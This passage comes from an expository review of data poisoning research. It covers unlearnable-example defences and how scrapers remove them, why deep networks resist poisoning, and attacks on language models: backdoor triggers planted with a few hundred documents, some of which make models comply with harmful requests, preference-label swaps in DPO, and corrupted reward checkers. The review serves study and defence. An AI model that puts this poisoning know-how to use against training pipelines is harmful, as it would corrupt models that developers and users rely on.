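The owner also needs to achieve less than an ordinary attacker. The perturbed images only have to add nothing to what a model learns from the clean ones, and by that standard the results of training on a mix of the two look fairly good.

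The altered share of the dataset can be small if it covers a whole class. When Yu and colleagues put error-minimizing noise on every image of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. Perturbing 10% of the data therefore lowered overall accuracy by about 9 points. Huang and colleagues applied their noise to the photos of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained network recognized those 50 in 16% of test photos, compared with 86% for everyone else.

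This protection works only if the scraper has no clean photos of the same person. It also weakens when a system compares two faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of names. Such a system can learn general facial features from other people's photos, and Huang and colleagues found that it still performed well on the 50 protected people.

### How a scraper can undo the effect

The main countermeasure is adversarial training. At each step, the scraper changes the training images within a fixed radius to raise the network's loss, then trains on the changed images. The network learns not to rely on patterns that such small changes can erase, which include most shortcuts.

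Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also proposed orthogonal projection, a method that needs much less computation. They train a linear classifier on the perturbed images, remove the components of each image that the classifier uses, and train a network on what remains. The table compares both methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced robust error-minimizing noise, which is designed to withstand adversarial training. The one-pixel shortcut changes the same pixel, by any amount, in every image of a class.

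| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimizing, per image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimizing, per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| NTGA | 40.8% | 84.9% | 82.2% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.9% | 87.1% | 25.8% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
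| One-pixel shortcut | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

For every dataset here, at least one method brought accuracy back to 84% or more, though neither fully matched ordinary training on clean data. Adversarial training also takes much more computation and can reduce accuracy on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet.

The robust noise protected data better in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, where an adversarially trained VGG19 network reached only 51.1% accuracy. They trained with a radius of 4/255, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used 8/255, which probably explains much of the difference. A scraper can choose the larger radius after seeing the data. NTGA gave almost no protection in either study. In the 2026 tests, accuracy was 83.4% with NTGA, against about 85% for clean data.

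Early papers reported that simple image processing did not help much. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of data augmentation, and the best restored accuracy to 58.5%. Later methods worked better. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review, converting images to grayscale or compressing them as JPEGs weakens many of these perturbations, including NTGA's. Another method adds random noise to the images, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the perturbation.

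Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that class-wise perturbations can give "a false sense of security". Their broader objection applies to every method in the table. An owner cannot change an image after others have copied it, so the protection fails if a scraper has even one technique that defeats it, including any invented later.

### Newer models and newer defences

Most of these experiments train a network from scratch on labelled images, but many developers now start from a model pretrained on other data. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that such pretraining weakens unlearnable examples. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached between 31% and 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the perturbation. Their review also cites evidence that error-minimizing noise, adversarial examples and NTGA fail against contrastive learning, presumably because it learns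 from images without labels and so has little use for a shortcut to the label.

Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to models that process images and text together. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) applies it to unauthorized fine-tuning, in which someone continues training an existing model on scraped data. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large models of this kind may resist existing methods better because of their size and extensive training. Researchers have also tried to prove an upper limit on the test accuracy of models trained on perturbed data, as *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes. Such a proof would answer the charge of false security only if it also covered training methods that scrapers might use later.

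Perturbed datasets can also harm people who have permission to use them. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that owners should declare the changes and embed a hidden watermark that authorized users can detect with a secret key. In their example, a company publishes perturbed driving footage, and an approved laboratory uses the key to check the data and then remove the noise. Scrapers would also learn from an open declaration that the data need cleaning, so the protection could not depend on going unnoticed.

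## Why deep networks on large datasets are hard to degrade

An amount of poison that ruins a linear model has usually lowered a deep network's accuracy by only a few points. The four common explanations are that a large network can fit bad points separately, that a large dataset dilutes their effect, that attackers cannot predict how training will end, and that they cannot make it produce the most harmful models. All four could be partly true. Any protection that comes from the network or the data should last, but the part that comes from poor attacks will shrink as attacks improve.

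### Room to fit bad points

A linear model uses the same weights for every input, so fitting a mislabelled point changes its predictions elsewhere. A large network may have enough parameters to fit that point while leaving its other outputs almost unchanged.

Networks can fit bad training points. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, and standard networks still learned to reproduce almost all of them. But memorizing errors can reduce accuracy. When the same team randomized only some of the labels, test error rose with the proportion randomized. A nearest-neighbour classifier memorizes its whole training set and copies the label of the closest training point, so if 3% of its labels are wrong at random, about 3% of its answers will be wrong for that reason.

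In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept every clean example and added many more with random labels. They tried several learning rates at each noise level and reported the best result.

| Dataset | Model | Random labels per clean label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Perceptron (no hidden layers) | 100 | 40% |
| MNIST | Four-layer convolutional network | 100 | 91% |
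| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer ResNet | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer ResNet | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

Larger networks generally coped better, as the capacity argument predicts. But memorization cannot explain these results, because the added examples were copies of the clean images. Each MNIST image appeared once with its correct label and about 100 times with random ones, and no network can match conflicting labels for the same image. On average, the correct class received 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong class received 10, so the correct class was still the best answer.

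Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the effects of the random labels cancel out. Their networks trained on batches of 128 examples, in which only one or two labels were guaranteed to be correct. The wrong labels pulled the parameters in many directions, while the slight excess of correct ones always pulled the same way. Larger batches made training more robust, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

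An attacker can prevent this cancellation by making the errors agree. In the MNIST example, one more label per image, always for the same wrong class, would tie that class with the correct one at 11 labels each. Rolnick and colleagues tested a similar bias with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* cites their work to support its near-zero losses at ε = 100%, but its fixed wrong labels are close to the case where Rolnick and colleagues' networks began to fail.

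Another of their experiments supports the capacity argument more directly. They diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled images from three sources and trained a six-layer network on each mixture. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, reduced accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did. Images of random noise did not reduce accuracy, however many were added.

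Capacity therefore helps explain why deep networks tolerate poison that looks nothing like the clean data. It offers much less protection against poison that resembles the clean data and whose errors all push the model in the same direction. Rolnick and colleagues stress that they did not study adversarial noise.

### More clean data

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tested two of the older attacks, the original SVM attack and the back-gradient attack, on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. With ε fixed at 3%, both did less damage as the training set grew.

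However, a larger training set also requires the attacker to make more poisoned images. At 3%, that means three for 100 clean images and 390 for the full set of 13,007. Both attacks create these images one at a time, so the weaker results could reflect a poorer search as well as a more robust model. Lu, Kamath and Yu also point out that testing on a small subset can hide how long an attack would take on the full dataset.

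Size alone does not protect a learner that minimizes average loss. Copying every clean and poisoned point 1,000 times leaves the average loss unchanged for every choice of parameters, so the best model is also unchanged. With 1,000 copies of the ten-point dataset, an attacker limited to x = 6 needs 3,334 poisoned points to reverse the classifier, which is still about a third of the number of clean points.

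More training examples help when they constrain weights that the smaller set left poorly determined. But under Suya and colleagues' conditions, the damage from an optimal attack levels off as the training set grows, so the benefit has a limit.

At least for linear models, attacking a larger dataset need not require optimizing more points. Koh and colleagues showed that copies of two distinct points are enough for many two-class learners. Using the same number of distinct points at every dataset size, and copying them to keep ε at 3%, would help separate the effect of dataset size from the difficulty of searching for effective points. A stronger attack, gradient canceling, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 11 percentage points on the full MNIST dataset with valid pixel values and ε at 3%, which suggests that the difficulty of the search mattered.

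More data helps against random errors. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Independent errors average out as the dataset grows, but an attacker can design errors that do not.

A large dataset also helps against an attacker who can supply only a fixed number of points. The 390 images that make up 3% of the digit dataset would be 0.03% of a dataset 100 times larger.

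### Predicting the result of training

To poison a deep network, an attacker has to anticipate a long training run with random starting weights and a random data order. The loss is not convex, and many different sets of parameters can fit the same data. The set that training reaches depends on the starting point and the algorithm, a problem Vicol and colleagues (2022) studied in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. Poison designed alongside one network might therefore fail against another trained from scratch.

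Attacks need to account for how the network responds to the poison. When Lu, Kamath and Yu ran a TGDA attack without updating the network, the poison lowered a three-layer MNIST network's accuracy by only 0.02 points, compared with 1.50 in the standard version. Taking 20 steps for the attacker and one for the network increased the drop to 1.71 points, but required about ten times the standard version's computation.

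There is less evidence that the randomness of training protects the model. TGDA's results varied little between runs, and an attacker does not have to predict the exact parameters if many possible outcomes are about equally harmful.

Lu, Kamath and Yu also compared two ways of updating the network during the attack. A warm start continues from the network's current parameters, while their cold start returned to the cleanly trained parameters before each step. The warm start did more damage to all three MNIST models, lowering the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points, compared with 0.80 for the cold start. This suggests that TGDA's poison was not overly specific to one training run. But the cold-start network was never more than one step from its clean parameters, so the test provides little evidence about restarting and training fully each time.

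The strongest objection is that we can't infer how much damage a better attack could do from how hard an attack is to optimize. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compared TGDA's poison with direct edits to the parameters of MNIST models. The table gives the size of each change relative to the clean parameters and the resulting accuracy drop in percentage points.

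| Model | Change from TGDA | Accuracy drop | Change from direct edit | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 0.5 | 22.55 |
| Three-layer network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 24.78 |

The poison moved the parameters farther than the direct edits did, but mostly in less harmful directions. Distance is only a rough guide, because two networks trained on the same clean data can have very different parameters. Still, much more harmful models lay closer to the clean ones than TGDA's models did.

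Gradient canceling, a better attack, then exploited some of this potential. Even with valid pixel values and ε at 3%, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by more than the 4.76 points TGDA did with as much poison as clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu conclude that earlier attacks were under-optimized. The difficulty of predicting training therefore helps explain why attacks on deep networks did so little damage before 2023, but it is poor evidence that the networks are robust.

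### Harmful models out of reach

Some harmful parameters may be impossible to produce with the amount of poison available. The reachability thresholds and the gradient canceling experiments support this claim for particular targets. When Lu, Kamath and Yu used as much poison as clean data but chose targets with thresholds above 100%, the attack could not reduce the training gradient to zero. Retraining produced most of the target's damage when they used as much poison as the estimated threshold required.

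| Dataset and model | Estimated threshold for ε | Target's accuracy drop | Drop after poisoning at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 98% | 24.78 | 23.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 129% | 21.69 | 19.98 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 108% | 24.77 | 22.79 |

But an attacker who wants general errors does not need to produce one exact network, and the same attack did much of this damage with ε at only 3%.

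Limits on the input are harder for an attacker to avoid. Clipping pixels to their normal range considerably weakened gradient canceling on MNIST. Such limits may matter even more in the final layer of a deep network, because the attacker can influence that layer only through the features of valid images.

### A linear model on a frozen network

Freezing the earlier layers helps separate these explanations. If a developer trains only a new linear classifier on a pre-trained network's features, the training problem is convex again. If deep networks resist poisoning mainly because attacks on them are hard to optimize, the vulnerability should return.

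Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, ran this test on CIFAR-10. They used two feature extractors pre-trained without labels, a ResNet-18 trained on the same images and a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The attacker knew the frozen network, the training procedure and the clean data.

The attacker can adjust the pixels directly, or use a method called feature matching:

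1. Choose harmful weights for the linear classifier.
2. Find poisoned features that cancel the clean gradient at those weights.
3. Pair each poisoned feature vector with the training image whose features are closest.
4. Adjust that image until its features approach the poisoned ones, with a penalty for changing the image too much.

The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points at ε = 3%. In the first row, the attacker inserts features directly into the linear classifier's training set, which may not be possible in practice. "Restricted" means the attacker clips pixels to the normal range and pays a penalty for changing the image.

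| Attack | Pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Gradient canceling, unrestricted images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient canceling, restricted images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| TGDA, restricted images | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | – | 7.21 |

The vulnerability returned when an attacker could control the features. A 3% dose of poison lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, and the poisoned features for the ResNet-18 were only slightly larger than normal ones. Finding real images that produced those features was difficult. Unrestricted gradient canceling used pixel values about 100 times larger than normal for the ResNet-18 and 290 times larger for the ResNet-50. Restricting the images removed most of the damage.

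The ImageNet result for feature matching also depended on 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images, which had unusually large pixel values. Removing them reduced the accuracy drop from 21.53 to 7.21 points, although they amounted to only 0.36% of the clean data. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a vision transformer, where inserting poisoned features lowered accuracy by 46.51 points and feature matching without abnormal images lowered it by 6.33.

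These results strongly suggest that limits on the input explain much of the protection that remains when the learner is convex. They do not prove that valid images can never produce the harmful features. Adversarial examples show that a barely visible change to an image can greatly change a network's features, so Lu and colleagues find it surprising that the harmful features are hard to produce and call for more study. A better search might find images that their method missed. Even the existing attacks with mostly normal-looking images caused a loss of about twice ε.

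They also added error-minimizing noise to every training image. The ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell to 19.9% when training started from random weights, to 68.8% when all layers started from pre-trained weights, and to 82.2% when only the linear classifier was trained. The network was more vulnerable here when it could learn new features. Capacity may help a network tolerate a few strange images, but it also lets the network learn a shortcut that appears in every image.

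### Calculating the worst label flips

An attack that does little damage does not prove that a stronger one would also fail. An exact robustness certificate avoids this problem because it gives the smallest number of changes to the training data that could alter a prediction, or the largest number of predictions that a given number of changes could alter.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) presents the first such certificate for neural networks. When a network is trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the final layer, its predictions approach those of an SVM as the network becomes wider. The SVM's kernel is the neural tangent kernel, the same measure of similarity that NTGA uses.

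This makes the bilevel problem manageable. The method replaces the SVM's training problem with its KKT conditions and represents each possible label flip as a yes-or-no variable. It then rewrites every product of variables exactly as linear constraints, so a solver can find the worst flips. The rewriting requires a table with an entry for every pair of labelled points, which means 40,000 entries for 200 points and 2.5 billion for 50,000. The problem is also NP-hard in the worst case.

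Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on graph neural networks, which classify an item using its own features and those of the items linked to it. Graph datasets often have few labels. An indiscriminate attack aims to do the most damage across the whole test set, and a collective certificate finds the single set of label flips that does this.

On a small social network of karate club members, flipping one well-chosen label reduced a graph neural network's accuracy by 50%. Removing the network's ReLU functions made it much more robust on this dataset, but the ranking of architectures varied between datasets. For most architectures, the worst-case damage levelled off over a middle range of the number of flips, which earlier attacks had not revealed.

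These networks are effectively infinitely wide, and an attacker can calculate the result of training them. Their fragility shows that capacity alone does not make a network robust to chosen label flips. But with so few labels, one flip changes a large share of them, and the links can spread its effect to many other items. Very wide networks of this kind also learn almost no new features during training, unlike most practical deep networks. The gap between the SVM and a network of width w is at most on the order of (ln w)/√w, with high probability. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces that bound by a factor of about 16.

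Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) extended exact certification to MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They report that the earlier method could handle only a few hundred labelled points. One case they cover is a wide network trained with a regression loss. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. In a two-class problem, each flip therefore shifts the prediction by a fixed amount, and sorting these amounts gives the fewest flips needed to change the predicted class.

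Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied this to the defence that takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. The standard certificate assumes that one flip can change any model's vote, so with ten models it cannot guarantee a prediction against more than five flips. They instead calculated how many flips each model could withstand. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, an ensemble of ten wide networks withstood up to 26.5% more flips than the standard method could guarantee with 1,000 networks.

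With ten parts, each network trains on about 5,000 images, and the result implies that changing its vote often takes many label flips. The calculation does not depend on any particular attack, so the result is consistent with larger datasets offering some real protection against label flips. It also limits indiscriminate damage, because an attack with r flips cannot change any prediction that takes more than r flips to change.

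Both exact methods cover only changes to labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same kernel to certify graph networks against poisoned features, but its guarantees are not exact, so a failed check does not prove that a successful attack exists. The strongest attacks on image networks change pixels but not labels, so the exact certificates do not cover them.

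## Degrading language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers first pre-train it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then post-train it on much smaller datasets to turn it into an assistant. An attacker could poison the data used in either stage.

Poisoned training data might make a language model worse on every prompt, make it produce gibberish only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, or make it give false answers on one subject. Only the first corresponds to indiscriminate attacks on classifiers. In the best-known results, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough, but those attacks used triggers.

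Researchers often measure general quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Gibberish after a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For their denial-of-service attack, they added imitation chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was a random string of characters. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons between answers.

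Poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training tokens made the finished models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.01% worked about as well, and 0.001%, or one million tokens, still had a clear effect. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, and their benchmark scores did not differ significantly.

All these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the share of poison or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger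 and then random tokens.

With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

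Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training attack survives post-training. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

"Denial of service" can also refer to an attack on computing resources. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) spent less than a dollar fine-tuning GPT-4o with a single poisoned example, which made it repeat itself until it reached its limit of 16,000 tokens. Such an attack can slow a service for everyone, which is a different harm from a general rise in wrong answers.

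### Why a trigger needs so few documents

The ten-point dataset shows why more clean data may not weaken a trigger. Each point gets a second feature, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for all ten clean points. The attacker adds one point at x = 6 with the label −1 and the trigger present. Least squares can fit this point exactly by giving the trigger a weight of −2.5, because 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = −1. The weight on x stays at 0.25, so the model still classifies every clean point correctly, but it predicts −1 for any of the ten inputs if the trigger is added.

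The table compares this point with one that has no trigger, for the original dataset and for 1,000 copies of it.

| Clean points | Weight on x after untriggered poison | Weight on x after triggered poison | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2498 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Clean data dilute the untriggered point because they contradict it, but they never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence about what should follow it. A network that learns in small steps still has to encounter the trigger often enough, which may be why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples.

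Poison meant to degrade ordinary answers has to compete with the clean text. If a common phrase appears in a million clean documents, always with the same continuation, adding 250 documents with a different continuation lowers the original continuation's frequency by only 0.025 percentage points. An attacker who chose a common phrase as the trigger would face the same problem. The near-constant number of documents therefore does not show that a few documents can lower a model's general accuracy. Souly and colleagues were not trying to lower it, since their attacker wanted the model to behave normally without the trigger.

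Clean data can even strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under instructions to answer in German, and every request for a list contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested under other names or no name, it answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Removing the name from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect.

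Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone are not enough for a model to learn whether the German influence is tied to the name or to the task. The clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name as the source. Their experiments used fine-tuning, so they support this explanation for triggers but do not show that pre-training works in exactly the same way.

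A trigger can still affect users who don't know about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a website owner could put one on a page to make a model produce gibberish when it retrieves the page for a user. Even then, the model fails only on prompts that lead it to retrieve that page.

### False answers on one subject

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack with no trigger. They wrote poisoned chats that favoured one side of 50 product comparisons, such as HP over Epson printers, and the wrong side of 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze or the Nile is longer. When these chats made up 0.1% of the training data, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, even on new questions and after post-training.

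Anyone who asks about the subject gets the biased answer, but the damage is limited to that subject, much as a trigger limits it to prompts containing the trigger. The poisoned text competes only with clean text about the same comparison, not with the whole dataset. In these experiments, 0.1% of the data was 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if divided evenly. That could easily be more than all the ordinary text comparing the two brands of printer.

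General tests may miss errors caused by poisoned training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. It reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

Three later papers on this kind of attack look for changes in a chosen area, so they don't measure how much poison it takes to make a model worse at everything. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests less recognizable text than Zhang and colleagues' imitation chats, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies false facts in continued pre-training, and *PoisonForge* (2026) studies fine-tuning attacks on a single task.

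### Lower quality on every prompt

Random text does little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pre-trained 124-million-parameter models on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was random. At a loss of 3.0, a 1% rise would increase perplexity by about 3%.

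They also trained simple classifiers on the models' features for four text-classification tasks. With linear classifiers, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one with 20% random tokens. Noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens lowered the average to 69.8%, but the difference disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

Ru and colleagues' proof assumes that random sequences and real text never overlap. Under that assumption, a model can learn to predict more gibberish after gibberish without changing its predictions for ordinary text. The random tokens in effect act as a trigger, one that almost no user would type. Rolnick and colleagues' images of pure noise were harmless to an image classifier in much the same way.

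Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They pre-trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text. For a poison share λ, the relative increase roughly followed

increase in perplexity ≈ C · λᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

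The exponent a was not a whole number, although a simple argument predicts that it would be. If the average loss changes smoothly as poison is added, a small share λ of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to λ. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it should rise in proportion to λ², and a tenth as much poison should do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models generally behave this way. They also show that a fractional exponent can arise when rare examples carry much of the useful information and the learner limits how strongly extreme examples count. They hypothesize that limited training time may play a similar role in language models.

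Both C and a increased with model size at a comparable stage of training, so a larger model can be harmed less than a smaller one when the share of poisoned data is low. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.3. At 10% poison, perplexity rises by about 10% for both. At 1% poison, it rises by 1% for the small model and 0.5% for the large one.

Low-quality text written by real people may do more lasting harm than random tokens. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) compares continued pre-training on junk posts from Twitter/X with the same training on control posts. It reports a decline that remained after attempts to repair it. The posts were not designed as an attack, so an attacker who chose posts deliberately might do more damage.

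Nobody appears to have measured how far carefully designed poison without a trigger could lower the general quality of a large language model. Ru and colleagues used random noise, so their results provide little evidence about text that an attacker has optimized, as gradient canceling optimizes images. Souly and colleagues described their experiments as the largest of their kind, but their poison had a trigger and their biggest model had 13 billion parameters. It is also unclear whether post-training would repair general damage in the much larger models now in use.

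### Swapping the preferred answer

In post-training, annotators often see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The probability that answer A beats answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. In place of r, it uses a multiple of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the original to give that answer.

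Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a reward model's training data is a label flip. If the model's score is linear in an answer's features, with weights w, the model is a logistic regression on z, the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The gradient of the loss is −z/(1 + e^(w·z)) before the swap and z/(1 + e^(−w·z)) after it, so the swap changes the gradient by exactly z, whatever the weights are.

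*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple form of DPO and uses it to build an attack. Because each swap shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, the attacker can look for a set of swaps whose shifts add up to the total needed to produce a chosen target model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate limits on the smallest number of swaps needed and show how to remove unnecessary ones from an existing attack. For larger language models, the shift generally changes with the parameters, which complicates the calculation.

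Randomly swapping preference labels does limited harm until the swaps approach half the data. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) applied DPO to a 770-million-parameter model for summarization and dialogue. They used a larger reward model to supply the correct preferences and to measure the win rate, the proportion of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the original model's.

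Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, the win rate fell below one half.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports DPO win rates on two other preference datasets, averaged over ten runs.

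| Labels swapped at random | Anthropic HH | UFB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

These tests stopped at 40%, where Gao, Alon and Metzler found that the loss becomes steep. Gao, Alon and Metzler also cite error rates of 19% to 37% among crowd workers' preferences, so real data may start closer to that point than an attacker's own swaps would suggest. If 30% of the labels are already wrong, swapping a random 30% of all labels raises the error rate to 42%.

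**Chosen swaps** are more efficient than random ones, as with other label flips. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO training on 42,537 comparisons about harmful requests. They trained a model on clean data, then swapped the comparisons in which this model most strongly favoured the correct answer. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when the poisoned prompts also contained a trigger. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

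| Comparisons poisoned | Random choice | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

When the attacker chose which comparisons to poison, poisoning 0.5% of them had about the same effect as poisoning 4% at random. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. On Mistral 7B, another model tested, swapping a chosen 25% had about the same effect as swapping a random 50%, and random poison with a trigger worked better than chosen poison without one. The comparison is useful because the same study tested both kinds of attack, but it measured harmful answers, so it does not show how much the swaps would reduce accuracy or writing quality.

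The attacker also needs to know the model. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, while the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models against preference poisoning meant to introduce hidden content or bias, and found that larger models were not always more resistant.

Defences designed for random label swaps can fail when the errors have a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests swaps that favour shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were swapped, a method designed to tolerate noise did worse than ordinary DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds few existing defences against deliberate swaps and proposes more.

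### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and the checker scores each attempt 1 if it appears correct and 0 if not, which serves as the reward. An attacker could corrupt the reference answers or tests that the checker uses.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a faulty checker by the proportion of correct attempts it accepts and the proportion of wrong attempts it accepts. J, the first rate minus the second, is the average advantage of a correct attempt over a wrong one. Correct attempts still earn more reward on average if J is positive, but wrong attempts earn more if it is negative. When a checker reverses its verdict at random with probability η, J is 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which random label noise shrinks the gap between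 two classifiers.

If the rates are known, the developer can correct for them. Write T for the proportion of correct attempts accepted and F for the proportion of wrong ones. Replacing each reward r with

(r − F) / (T − F)

makes the average reward 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a correction of this kind and estimates the error rates during training. An attacker could get around a correction that uses the same rates for every problem. If the checker reverses its verdict on the 10% of problems that involve geometry and is otherwise perfect, the average J is 0.8, but on geometry it is −1.

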